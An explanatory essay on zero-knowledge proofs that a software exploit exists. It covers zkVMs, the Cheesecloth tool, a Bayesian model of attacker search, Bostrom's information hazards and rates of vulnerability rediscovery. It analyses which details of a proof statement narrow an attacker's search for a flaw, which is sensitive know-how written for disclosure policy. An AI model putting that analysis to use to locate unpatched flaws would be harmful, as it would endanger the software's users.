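# What a zero-knowledge proof of an exploit's existence still discloses

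## What does a zero-knowledge proof of an exploit prove, and what does it hide?

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true while keeping the evidence for it secret. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s, and cryptocurrencies such as Zcash use it to hide who pays whom. Security researchers have since used it to prove that an attack on a piece of software works while keeping the attack itself private. Such a proof, published without the attack, is a *proof of existence*.

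Suppose a program asks for a user's name and copies the answer into a 64-byte space in memory without checking its length. A 200-character name overwrites whatever lies beyond that space, and the program crashes. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. The 200-character name is an *exploit*, an input that uses the vulnerability to produce a stated effect, here a crash. The program is the exploit's *target*, its *vendor* is whoever maintains it, and the *patch* is the change that adds the check. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023) stress the distinction between vulnerability and exploit in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, because automated testing finds many bugs but only rarely a working attack.

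The usual way to deal with a vulnerability is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder reports it privately to the vendor and publishes it after a patch or a deadline. CERT, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a process that begins when someone finds the vulnerability and ends when the people who run the software deploy the patch or another mitigation.

### Why researchers wanted such proofs

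Coordinated disclosure depends on vendors taking reports seriously. *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020), an early plan for proofs of exploits from the security company Trail of Bits, starts from the problem of vendors who dismiss reports. A researcher facing such a vendor can stay silent, knowing that users are at risk, or publish the vulnerability to pressure the vendor, which also informs attackers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work. Its *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes the same dilemma and adds that a researcher who publishes may be sued.

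Many vendors pay bounties for vulnerabilities, but Green and colleagues describe a standoff in which neither side wants to go first. The vendor suspects the researcher of overselling the exploit, while the researcher suspects that the vendor will look at it and then decide it doesn't meet the criteria. Researchers have usually responded with a video of the exploit doing something that should be impossible, such as launching the calculator. But anyone can doctor a video, and no video can establish that the machine shown has the configuration the vendor specified. A zero-knowledge proof would replace the video, and if the vendor still did nothing, the researcher could post the proof on a public website to warn users.

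### Statement, witness and simulator

The theory is much older than this application. It began with the observation that ordinary proofs usually reveal more than the truth of the theorem. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives the example of a network in which some round trip passes through every point exactly once. The easy way to prove this is to draw the round trip, but that also shows the verifier the route. A researcher who proves that the program crashes by handing over the 200-character name likewise reveals more than the fact that it crashes.

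Formally, the proof involves a public *statement* x, a secret *witness* w, and a test R that anyone who had both could run. R(x, w) is 1 when w makes x true and 0 otherwise. In the example, x might be the claim that version 1.4 of the program, started with its default settings, crashes on some input of at most 1,000 bytes. The witness is the 200-character name, and R runs version 1.4 on w and returns 1 if it crashes. ZKProof (2018), a standardisation effort, calls R a *relation*, meaning a set of permissible pairs (x, w), and the statement claims that the set contains a pair with this x.

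*Completeness* means that an honest prover who holds w can always convince the verifier. *Soundness*, as *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) defines it, means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. For Goldwasser and colleagues, "negligible" means that, for every fixed k, the verifier accepts a false statement with probability at most n⁻ᵏ once the statement's length n is large enough. Repeating the exchange can reduce the error below 2⁻ⁿ.

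For exploits one wants slightly more than this. Somebody might establish by pure reasoning that a crashing input has to exist and still not have one. A *proof of knowledge* closes the gap by establishing that the prover knows a witness. The university lecture notes *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Notes* define it through an extractor, an algorithm that could recover w from any prover able to convince the verifier. (A real verifier cannot do the same, because the extractor may rewind the prover and question it again.)

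*Zero knowledge* means that the exchange gives the verifier nothing beyond the truth of x. The definition relies on a *simulator*, an efficient algorithm that receives x but has no access to w or the prover, yet produces records of conversations that no efficient test can tell from real ones. If a simulator exists for every efficient verifier, honest or not, then a verifier could have produced such records itself from x alone, so the real conversation gives it no usable information about w.

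In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover wants to show that a number y is not a square, meaning that no z² leaves the remainder y when divided by a large number m. The verifier tosses a coin n times, picks a fresh random z each time, and sends the remainder of z² on heads or of z²y on tails. The prover has to name each coin. If y is not a square, the heads numbers are squares and the tails numbers are not, so a prover who can tell the two apart names every coin correctly. If y is a square, both kinds look alike, and the prover can only guess, with probability 2⁻ⁿ of getting every coin right. An honest verifier gets back only its own coin tosses, a record it could have written without any prover. A dishonest verifier might learn more, because it could send 42 in place of a number it had computed and find out whether 42 is a square. Nobody knew how to simulate that, so Goldwasser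 and colleagues conceded that this version might not be zero-knowledge and supplied a repaired one.

Anyone could fake a record of a live proof by writing the questions and answers together. The live exchange can still be convincing because the prover has to answer questions it did not choose. A published proof has no live verifier, so the prover typically derives the questions by hashing its own earlier messages. This keeps the prover from picking the questions freely and lets anyone check the proof later.

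Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991) that every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, assuming that secure encryption exists. NP covers the claims that a computer can check quickly once it has a witness. "Some input crashes this program within a million steps" is such a claim. The witness is the input, and anyone who has it can check the claim by running the program.

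### From a crash to a checkable computation

That theorem promises a proof, though not a practical one. Proof systems work on logic gates or arithmetic, so someone has to restate the crash in those terms. Trail of Bits proposed a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of logic gates, that returns true only if the exploit succeeds. Josh Baron, who managed the DARPA programme, described the same idea to SC Media, with a circuit that outputs 1 for a useful exploit and 0 for anything else. For the name-reading program, the circuit would follow the copying byte by byte, check that each step matches what the processor would do, and set a flag when a byte lands outside the 64-byte space. The prover supplies the 200 characters as inputs that the verifier cannot see. The verifier has the circuit and accepts the claim after checking a proof that the circuit outputs 1.

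Writing such circuits by hand is slow and error-prone. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, avoids this by using a single circuit for a whole processor, so it can prove the run of any program for that processor. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes how one works. The machine runs the program and records its registers, memory and control signals at every instruction in a table called the execution trace. A system of equations constrains the rows. For example, where the program adds two registers, an equation requires the result to equal their sum modulo 2³². The prover then produces a short proof that all the equations hold, and the verifier checks it without rerunning the program or seeing the table.

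The program inside a zkVM, called the *guest*, makes its results public by committing outputs. A guest that fails partway commits nothing, as Tan and colleagues explain. If the name-reading program ran as the guest and crashed, the prover would therefore have no result to prove. Instead, the guest has to be a checker that emulates the target, feeds it the private input, detects the overflow and commits the public output "crashed". The verifier checks the proof against that output and an identifier of the guest's compiled code. Google used SP1, a popular zkVM, for the proofs it published in 2026.

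Zero knowledge is an optional feature of these systems, despite their name. Many users only want short proofs that take little computation to check, and *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) lists completeness and soundness as given and zero knowledge as an extra. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), which discusses proofs of exploits against programs on the Ethereum blockchain, concludes that making a proof short is not enough to hide the trace. A prover who relies on shortness alone may leak part of the attack.

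Soundness is a property of the mathematics, and the software that implements it may not be sound. Wen and colleagues tested six production zkVMs and found 14 previously unknown bugs. An older bug in a zkVM called OpenVM let a cheating prover prove a run that never happened. OpenVM split a 12-bit constant into two pieces but didn't check that the upper piece fit in four bits, so the prover could pass off the hexadecimal value 1FFF as FFF. Even a zkVM with no bugs proves only how the compiled code ran, and the compiled code may not match the source that people read. Of 88 known compiler bugs that Tan and colleagues collected, 48 made a guest program on SP1 commit a wrong output, though existing programs rarely trigger them by accident.

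Green and colleagues warn that even a sound proof may mean nothing if the statement it proves is badly chosen. If R in the example counted an error message as a crash, every over-long name would be a witness, even after the patch. They also describe a subtler problem with defences that place a program's memory at random addresses: a prover working alone can try one layout after another until the exploit succeeds. The proof then shows that the exploit works for some layout, which is a much weaker claim than that it works on a stranger's machine.

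### The guarantee covers the witness only

A zero-knowledge proof protects the witness w but not the statement x. The simulator receives x as input, so the definition assumes that the verifier has it, and the simulator only has to succeed when x is true. Goldreich and colleagues write that these proofs yield nothing "except that the assertion is indeed valid". That exception is harmless for a theorem about networks, because the prover wants to communicate that the theorem is true. For the name-reading program, the exception includes the target, the version, the settings, the kind of effect, a bound on the length of the input, and the fact that somebody has already found a working exploit. A perfect proof makes all of this public, with far more certainty than a rumour or a press release could.

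*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023), which presents a tool for proving vulnerabilities in ordinary software, makes the same distinction: the proof adds no information about the witness, but the statement can itself reveal something about the secret input. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes that the organiser of a bug bounty plant a bug and prove its existence to the participants "without giving any hint on how to find it". This description fits the proof but is too strong for the statement, which at least names the software to search. That disclosure is acceptable to a bounty organiser, who wants people to look for the bug, but usually not to a researcher with a live exploit against other people's systems.

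Everyone who receives the proof learns x, so posting it on a website discloses x to the public. A researcher who shows it only to the vendor discloses no more than an ordinary private report would. The prover can make x less specific, for example by proving that one of ten named programs crashes, but cannot leave out the target, because the verifier needs something public to check the proof against.

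### How a hash commitment differs

A *hash commitment* is an older tool that takes much less computation and does not disclose the target. The author runs a document through a cryptographic hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the fingerprint or find a second document that matches it, so the author is bound to the original document and can reveal it later.

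The AI company Anthropic has used hash commitments on a large scale. In April 2026 it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Vendors had not yet patched more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of some of the reports and exploits and promised to release the documents once disclosure was complete. One hash was for a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' machines apart. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger (2026) held 7,349 hashes. Until the maintainers hear of a finding, its entry contains only the hash and a date, and the project and the class of bug appear only when the disclosure window closes. A reader can then download the underlying record, hash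 it, and compare the result with the old entry, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

A bare hash doesn't help anyone search for the vulnerability, provided that nobody can guess the document and hash the guess. It also gives a sceptic nothing to check before the document is revealed. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that a commitment proves nothing about the contents of the files and that "they could be empty". Even if the author is honest, the vulnerability may not be real. Anthropic's ledger has a category for withdrawn entries, which includes findings that the company retracted or that duplicated a known issue. Before the company marked these entries, their hashes looked no different from the rest.

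## What does the published statement tell an attacker?

Augot's *Zero-knowledge proofs of software vulnerabilities* uses a chess puzzle to explain what a zkVM makes public. The guest program reads a position and a move, commits the position as public output, plays the move, and fails unless the result is checkmate. Whatever the guest doesn't commit stays hidden by default, so a reader of the proof sees the position but not the move. The reader also learns that the position contains a mate in one, and can find it by trying the few dozen legal moves.

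A statement about an exploit rarely reveals this much, because a program accepts far more inputs than a chess position has moves. It still narrows an attacker's search, by an amount that depends on what the prover has to make public.

### What a checkable statement has to fix

The verifier has to know what the exploit runs against. In the system that Green and colleagues built for the MSP430, a small processor common in embedded devices, this is the target's compiled binary, which they chose partly because source code is often unavailable. The runtime environment has to be public too. *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* (2021), a set of slides from the HCSS conference, notes that memory protections, memory layout and the program's calls to the operating system all depend on the processor and runtime. An attacker looking for the exploit learns little from default settings. But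 if the exploit needs an optional feature, the settings reveal which one, and a statement with address randomisation switched on shows that the prover has some way around it.

A range of affected versions helps an attacker more than a single version number, which doesn't narrow the search much because the flaw may be twenty years old. If the prover adds that version 1.3 of the name-reading program is safe, an attacker can compare 1.3 with 1.4 and read only the code that changed. The prover can't easily prove in zero knowledge that 1.3 is safe, because no single input shows that every input is harmless. But users want to know which versions to avoid, so the prover has a reason to say it anyway.

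The secret input has to enter the program somewhere, and the verifier can see where. When Cuéllar and colleagues used their tool Cheesecloth to prove that a flaw existed in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, they replaced the function that reads from the network with one that fetches the malicious request from secret memory. Anyone who inspects the modified program can see that the attack arrives over the network. For FFmpeg, which records, converts and streams audio and video, they gave Cheesecloth a module that calls the video decoder. An attacker who sees that module can skip the audio code when looking for the flaw.

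A statement gives away less about the flaw if it describes the damage an exploit does rather than the flaw itself. Green and colleagues tested their system on Microcorruption, a set of hacking exercises in which the player has to open a smart lock. Every exploit ends in the same forbidden system call, UNLOCK, but the underlying flaws include a password left in the binary, buffer overflows, and format-string bugs, in which the program treats a user's text as formatting instructions. A reader who knows only that the lock opens can't tell which of these the prover used. If the statement instead named "an out-of-bounds write", the reader would know to search code that fills buffers. Describing the damage also tells the vendor more about how serious the flaw is, but it is harder because the prover needs a complete exploit.

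Cheesecloth proves that the flaw itself exists, but it doesn't reveal which of several memory errors is involved. It raises the same flag whether a program uses memory before initialising it, uses or frees memory it has already freed, or accesses memory outside a buffer. The prover also commits to the error's address without revealing it.

A proof circuit has a fixed size, so the prover has to publish a limit on the number of steps, and often on the length of the input or the amount of memory. A 1,000-byte limit on the name rules out attacks that need a large file, and a step limit rules out any code that the program can't reach within that many steps.

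The prover's name and the date are usually published with x, though they aren't part of it. Green and colleagues chose a kind of proof that anyone can check without contacting the prover, partly because researchers might not want strangers connecting to a machine that holds a live exploit. A researcher could post such a proof anonymously, but if the prover is named, readers can study their earlier publications for hints. Tan and colleagues describe how Google backed its claims about breaking elliptic-curve cryptography without disclosing its quantum designs. Anyone could look up what Google's researchers had published before.

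### What provers reveal to save computation

The statement must specify a target and an effect, or there is no claim to check. The prover has more freedom in choosing the limits. A proof needs some limit on the number of steps, but the only reason to choose a low one is that a higher limit requires more computation.

Green and colleagues publish the exact number of processor cycles that the exploit takes to run. Their emulator runs the target until the forbidden call occurs, and their software then assembles a circuit for a run of that length. For an exercise called Cusco, the number is 5,178. An attacker can run the same binary on candidate inputs, count the cycles, and give less attention to approaches whose counts are far from 5,178. The count also depends on the length of the input, because the emulated processor reads it one byte at a time. The count is only a hint, since the attacker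 may find a different exploit with a different count.

The same paper calls publishing the running time a standard relaxation and notes that a prover can pad the run to conceal it. In its benchmarks, the Cusco proof took 21 seconds to produce and filled 269 MB. The longest exercise, Vladivostok, ran for 50,823 cycles, and its proof took 454 seconds and filled about 6 GB. Proving time and proof size depend on the length of the run whatever the technique, so padding Cusco to Vladivostok's length would multiply both by about 22.

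Cuéllar and colleagues publish an upper limit on steps instead of an exact count. They tried Cheesecloth on three vulnerabilities that were already public: one in GRIT, which converts images for the Game Boy Advance, one in FFmpeg, and Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw disclosed in 2014.

| Target | Public effect | Public limit on steps | Time to prove | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | Memory error | About 6,000 | 2 min 42 s | 416 MB |
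| FFmpeg | Out-of-bounds access | About 76,000 | 1 h 10 min | 10 GB |
| OpenSSL | Password from one connection leaks to another | 1.3 million | 23 h 41 min | 203 GB |

(For OpenSSL, the paper elsewhere gives about 37 hours and 460 GB.)

Heartbleed resembles the flaw in the name-reading program, except that it lets an attacker read memory instead of overwriting it. A client sends the server a short text and states its length. The server sends back that many bytes without checking the length, so a client that overstates it also receives whatever lies beyond the text in memory. To prove that this is a leak, Cuéllar and colleagues had to mark where secrets enter and leave the program. They changed the login function to label every byte of a password with its connection. They also changed the function that writes to the network to detect bytes with another connection's label. The verifier has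 to see these changes, because otherwise the prover could define harmless traffic as a leak.

A reader therefore learns that the server sends one client's password to another. The labels also work only for data that the program moves around in simple ways, without branching on secret values, so the reader learns that the leak is of this kind. Cuéllar and colleagues stress that the statement gives no direct indication of the missing check, or even that heartbeat requests are involved. That is true, but a searcher could reasonably start with the code that builds replies out of requests, which is a far smaller job than reading all of OpenSSL. (This is admittedly easier to see with hindsight.)

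The largest saving came from running part of the program publicly, outside the proof. The server starts up and handles an ordinary login before the malicious request has any influence, so the prover and verifier can each run this part themselves and start the proof from the resulting contents of memory. This reduced the OpenSSL proof from 25 million steps to 1.3 million. At the same speed, proving all 25 million steps would take nearly three weeks. But this also shows the reader exactly what state the server is in when the secret input first affects it.

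For FFmpeg, the researchers had to divide the program by hand because it alternates between secret and public work. It splits the secret file into packets, sets up the decoder from public settings, and then runs the part that contains the vulnerability. According to Cuéllar and colleagues, the only thing revealed about the malicious GIF is that it triggers an out-of-bounds access within 76,000 steps. But the verifier has to agree to the divided program, and so also learns that the file is a GIF. Because FFmpeg handles many formats, the file's format is probably the most useful clue in the statement.

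Other systems leak more. The vRAM system saves work by fitting the circuit to the instructions that the exploit executes. This makes the list of instructions public, and Cuéllar and colleagues write that a verifier "could easily discover where the vulnerable code is". Pantry and Buffet publish a limit for every loop. In the name-reading program, a limit of 200 on the copying loop and 20 on all the others would reveal where the flaw is.

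Cheesecloth gets some of vRAM's saving without publishing the instructions. It builds small specialised circuits for individual stretches of the program and hides the order in which the exploit runs them. An analysis of the program, which doesn't use the exploit, decides how many copies of each circuit to include. This made the overall circuit 41% smaller for GRIT, but only 6% smaller for OpenSSL. Someone still has to choose how many times the analysis unrolls each loop, and a prover who bases that choice on the exploit could leak information again. Cheesecloth also can't handle exceptions, which let a program jump to error-handling code, so the prover has to reveal that the exploit doesn't trigger any. Cuéllar and colleagues warn provers to be careful with concessions like this.

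They also argue that the field needs a formal account of what these statements leak, which they leave to future work. Green and colleagues are less worried, and write that their techniques do not make it easier for attackers to discover or exploit vulnerabilities. This is fair for the proof itself, but an attacker who finds the proof on a public website also gets the binary, the effect and the cycle count.

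Provers who use a modern zkVM have less reason to reveal details for speed, because they don't need to fit its circuit to the exploit. But the published statement includes the guest's code as well as its public output, since a verifier has to read the code to know what the proof means. If the guest emulates only a GIF decoder, its code reveals that the exploit targets the GIF decoder, even if the only public output is "crashed".

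The same problem arises on the Ethereum blockchain. According to *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs*, a proof of an exploit there keeps the transactions private and makes public only the initial and final state roots, which are fingerprints of the blockchain's entire state. The two roots alone don't establish an exploit, because any ordinary payment also changes the root. The prover must also state what is wrong with the final state, for example that a particular contract has lost its funds, and this identifies the target.

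Some attacks work by making a program run for a very long time, so the prover can't hide the running time. Galois, the company behind Cheesecloth, has been working on proofs that an input can do this. In Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth*, the engineer James Parker writes that verifying 10 trillion cycles directly would take decades or centuries, so the tool reasons about the run with symbols in place of concrete values. That makes the proof feasible, but an attacker still learns that some input makes the program run that long, and can start looking for it in the loops.

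### Counting the leak in bits

Bits give a rough measure of how much the statement discloses. Suppose a library has 4,000 functions, the flaw is in one of them, and a searcher initially considers each equally likely. Identifying the flawed function takes log₂(4000), or about 12, bits of information.

According to the statement, the input enters through the image loader, from which only 500 of the 4,000 functions are reachable. This gives the searcher log₂(4000/500) = 3 bits. The effect is an out-of-bounds write, and 60 of the 500 functions write to buffers, which adds log₂(500/60), or about 3.1 bits. Only 15 of those 60 can run within the published limits on steps and input length, which adds another log₂(60/15) = 2 bits. In total, the statement gives the searcher log₂(4000/15), or about 8 of the 12 bits, and leaves 15 functions to read.

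The order in which the searcher applies the clues changes each clue's share of the total, but not the total itself. If the effect alone would have left the same 60 functions, a searcher who started with the effect would learn nothing more from the entry point. A detail therefore can't be judged harmless in isolation, and removing one doesn't necessarily remove all the bits listed next to it.

Attackers don't consider every function equally likely to contain the flaw. They already suspect old code that parses complicated files, and if the flaw is there, they learn less than 8 bits from the statement. Those bits measure only information about the flaw's location. An attacker might read fifteen short functions in an afternoon, but can miss a subtle flaw even after many readings, and would still have to turn it into an exploit after finding it.

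We can still use the example to compare the prover's choices. If the prover pads the limits until they exclude nothing, the searcher has 60 functions to read instead of 15. If the prover keeps the tight limits but also announces that the previous version is safe, and only 3 of the 15 functions have changed since that version, the searcher gains another 2.3 bits and has only those 3 to read.

### Saying less, and what it costs

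Padding the number of steps is the easiest choice to defend. It takes the prover more computing time, but users lose nothing because they don't need the exact number.

The prover can also hide the target in a list of N programs by proving only that at least one of them is exploitable. Hazay, Heath and colleagues define this kind of proof in *LogRobin++*. The two sides agree on a set of circuits, and the prover shows that it has an input that satisfies one of them, without revealing the input or which circuit it satisfies.

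*Stacked Garbling for Disjunctive Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, by Heath and Kolesnikov, demonstrates a proof that one of four pieces of C code has a memory bug, without revealing which one. Each piece is about 30 to 50 lines long. For each, the verifier generates a scrambled circuit from a random seed, and the prover can obtain the circuit's "yes" output only by running it on an input that triggers a bug. The verifier combines all four circuits with exclusive-or and sends the result, which is no bigger than a single circuit. The prover then collects the seeds for the three pieces it doesn't need, through a protocol that hides from the verifier which three they are. The prover uses these seeds to rebuild three of the circuits and cancel them out, leaving the circuit for the buggy piece. A further check stops the prover from collecting all four seeds and forging the answer.

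The whole proof took 0.15 seconds and 1.5 MB of communication. Adding more pieces of code would increase the computation for both sides but not the communication. The verifier has to take part live, so this version suits a private negotiation with a vendor better than a public posting.

For published proofs, the extra work of hiding which program is used depends on how similar the programs on the list are. If they all run on the same processor, a processor circuit can treat them as data. The prover secretly loads one of them and shows that it is on the list. Goel, Hall-Andersen and colleagues call this set membership in *Speed-Stacking*, and it needs a circuit only slightly larger than the one for a single program. However, a processor circuit's generality also adds work. The one that Green and colleagues built uses 10,691 AND gates for every instruction, however simple.

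A circuit made for one program takes less computation to run but can't be used for another program. Joining N such circuits with an "or" multiplies the prover's work by at least N. A universal circuit, which can simulate any circuit up to a certain size, usually requires even more work. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a circuit for the AES cipher has 33,616 gates, and the universal circuit that can simulate it has 11,794,323.

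Their own method uses the simulator, the algorithm that produces convincing records without a witness. The prover makes an honest proof for the program it can exploit and runs the simulator for all the others. The protocol lets the prover fake all but one. This saves work whenever simulating is faster than proving. If each circuit has size S, the prover's work with one proof system falls from roughly N × S to roughly N + S, ignoring logarithmic factors. With another system, Bulletproofs, the simulator takes about as long as the prover, so the method saves little.

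Cryptography can therefore make a long list practical, but the list becomes less useful to every reader as it grows. Suppose the prover names ten libraries like the one above, each with 15 candidate functions. An attacker now has 150 functions to read instead of 15. But if nothing else distinguishes the ten libraries, a user of any one of them has only a one-in-ten chance of being affected. Few users would give up a library on those odds, and each vendor can reply that the flaw is probably in somebody else's code. In practice the attacker may do better than the user, because a prover's reputation for work on one of the libraries makes the other nine less plausible.

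Being vague about the effect has a similar drawback. The statement "the program misbehaves" barely helps someone search for the exploit, but server operators need to know whether the exploit crashes the server or takes it over.

As a milder compromise, the prover can hide the version by listing every release of one program and proving that the exploit works on at least one of them. This set-membership statement takes little computation to prove if the releases run on the same processor. Attackers then can't compare a safe release with a vulnerable one, but they lose little else, since neighbouring releases share most of their code. Users know to pay attention, but they can't tell whether their release is vulnerable or whether switching to another would help.

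A statement that lists several programs without identifying the vulnerable one can still be useful if users of all of them can take the same precaution. For example, if the list contains ten libraries that load images and the prover states that the attack arrives in a GIF, users of all ten can refuse GIFs for a while without knowing which library has the flaw. But an attacker who reads the statement also learns to start with the ten libraries' GIF decoders.

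## How much does knowing that a flaw exists help others find it?

Even if a prover published a statement that gave no clue to where the flaw is, attackers would still learn that the program contains a flaw worth finding. Searching takes time and money, and many searches turn up nothing, so this knowledge can determine whether anyone looks and for how long.

### A simple search model

An attacker is deciding whether to search a program for a flaw, and thinks the flaw exists with probability p. If it does, the attacker finds it at a rate of λ per day, which is roughly the chance of finding it on any one day. The flaw is worth V to the attacker, and each day of searching costs c.

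Every fruitless day makes the attacker less confident. A search of t days misses an existing flaw with probability e^(−λt), so by Bayes' rule the probability that the flaw exists after t fruitless days is

pₜ = p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p).

One more day of searching brings in pₜ·λ·V on average, so the attacker should continue while this exceeds c, or equivalently while pₜ > c/(λV).

With illustrative values of λ = 0.02, V = $200,000 and c = $1,000, the threshold is 1,000/(0.02 × 200,000) = 0.25. At p = 0.1, the first day would bring in $400 on average and cost $1,000, so nobody starts.

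At p = 0.5, the first day brings in $2,000 on average, so the attacker starts. After about 55 fruitless days (ln 3 / 0.02), the probability that the flaw exists has dropped to 0.25, and the attacker quits. A search of that length finds an existing flaw two times out of three, and the flaw exists half the time, so the chance of success is one in three. The attacker's expected profit is about $22,500.

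A proof that the flaw exists raises p to 1, and days of unsuccessful searching no longer lower it. Each further day of searching still brings in $4,000 on average, so the attacker continues until they find the flaw. The search takes 50 days on average and yields an expected profit of $150,000.

The prover holds a working exploit, so the flaw does exist. What matters is therefore how likely an attacker is to find an existing flaw with and without the proof:

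| Attacker's initial p | Days before quitting | Chance of finding an existing flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 165 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 285 | 99.7% |
| 1 (after a proof) | Never quits | 100% |

### When existence is no surprise

Proof that a flaw exists matters a lot to an attacker who had put the chance of one at 0.1, but very little to one who had put it at 0.99. People who attack large programs, such as browsers or video libraries, usually start close to 0.99 because they already assume that the programs have flaws. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them random inputs to see what crashes them, has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects since 2016, according to *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

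If a searcher already gives a flaw's existence probability p, learning that it exists provides log₂(1/p) bits of information, or about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99. In the earlier example of a library with 4,000 functions, the conditions in the statement provided about 8 bits. For a large program, then, nearly all the help comes from the conditions.

However, p must be the probability of the specific flaw that the statement describes. An attacker may be sure that a browser has some flaw but doubt that it has one that takes over the computer as soon as the user opens a web page. Proof that such a flaw exists would therefore give the attacker new information. So would proof of a flaw in a small, carefully checked program, or in an encryption algorithm that experts have studied for years without breaking.

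Proof that a flaw exists won't attract attackers if the flaw is too hard to find. At λ = 0.004, a search takes 250 days and costs $250,000 on average, which is more than the flaw is worth. But if the proven statement also rules out half the code, and this doubles λ to 0.008, the expected cost falls to $125,000 and the search becomes profitable.

### Somebody has already found it

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker knows λ. In practice, attackers don't know how hard a flaw is to find, but a proof that somebody has found it also gives them some evidence of the difficulty.

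Suppose half of all flaws are easy to find, with λ = 0.02 per day, and half are hard, with λ = 0.001. A hard flaw takes 1,000 days to find on average, so it isn't worth looking for at $1,000 a day. Suppose also that an ordinary researcher publishes a proof after searching for 50 days. A search of that length finds 63% of easy flaws and 5% of hard ones, so there is a 93% chance that the flaw is easy.

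A prover that could search a hundred times faster, such as a company with a powerful AI model and a lot of computing power, would almost certainly have found the flaw whether it was easy or hard to find. The probability that the flaw is easy then stays at about 50%. A proof from a lone researcher is therefore more encouraging to ordinary attackers than the same proof from a leading laboratory.

This also changes how long attackers persist. They know that the flaw exists, but each day they fail to find it makes it more likely to be one of the hard ones. With the same costs as before, an attacker who starts at 93% quits after about 204 days, and one who starts at 50% quits after about 70. So the claim that a searcher with a proof never gives up assumes that the searcher knows λ.

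A proof may also draw in more people. Ten people searching independently at λ = 0.02 will take 5 days on average to make the first discovery, while one would take 50. They won't all be attackers. Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch (2010) compared public with secret source code by modelling bug hunting as a race between people who want to fix errors and people who want to exploit them. Publishing the code makes errors easier to find and brings in more searchers on both sides. A public proof starts a similar race. If a well-meaning searcher wins it and reports the flaw, the vendor can then start on a patch.

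Someone who starts searching because of a proof may also find a different flaw, which would be just as useful to an attacker. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, AI agents that were trying to reproduce known flaws found others by accident. Their inputs crashed the patched versions of programs in 759 cases, and 35 of those inputs still crashed the latest version. The researchers traced these 35 to nine previously unreported vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for an average of 969 days.

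### Bostrom's information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes.

A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A published exploit is a data hazard, and a zero-knowledge proof removes it by keeping the exploit secret. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, without the details. Bostrom's examples include using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. He adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible sometimes makes others more likely to succeed in copying it. In the search model, such a demonstration raises p and may also raise the attacker's estimate of λ.

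An *attention hazard* is the risk created by drawing attention to information, even when everybody already has it. An adversary has countless ways to do harm, and pointing out a few especially promising ones makes the search much shorter. This is the more relevant hazard for large programs. Attackers already know that image decoders have flaws, but a proof about a particular decoder gives them a reason to work on that one now.

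Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices that an idea is being hidden may infer that it is valuable. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. A proof of existence makes its secret more conspicuous than most, since the prover announces exactly what it is withholding and shows that it works.

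Two other categories concern the prover. A *signalling hazard* arises when an action reveals a hidden quality of the person who takes it. Researchers often want to publish a proof because it signals their skill, but others can also learn from it whose work to study. A *knowing-too-much hazard* arises when having information makes someone a target. Thieves can't extract an exploit from a proof, but they can learn from it who has one.

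In Bostrom's classification by effect, the risk from a proof is mainly an *enemy hazard*, in which an enemy gains information and becomes more dangerous. Bostrom catalogues these harms but deliberately does not assess how common or serious they are, or whether the benefits outweigh them. Answering those questions requires evidence about how people search for flaws.

### How often people find the same flaw anyway

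Several researchers have measured *rediscovery*, in which someone independently finds a flaw that another person has already found. They mainly wanted to learn whether governments should keep vulnerabilities secret and whether looking for them does any good. Their figures are for flaws that nobody had announced, so they give a baseline rate of rediscovery that a proof would increase.

Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, as summarised by Ozment (2005) in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, argues that a program contains so many vulnerabilities that two people are unlikely to find the same one. On this argument, a researcher who reports a flaw rarely beats an attacker to it. Attackers learn from the report and the patch about a flaw they wouldn't have found on their own, and many users are slow to install the patch.

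Ozment measured how often people independently found the same flaw, using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited a finder for 182 of the 288 vulnerabilities in them. Two or three people had independently found 14 of those 182, or 7.69%. Ozment confirmed this through the finders' public reports or by writing to them. The figure is probably an undercount, because Microsoft didn't always credit later finders and people had no reason to report a flaw after its patch came out, which took between 43 and 758 days for these 14.

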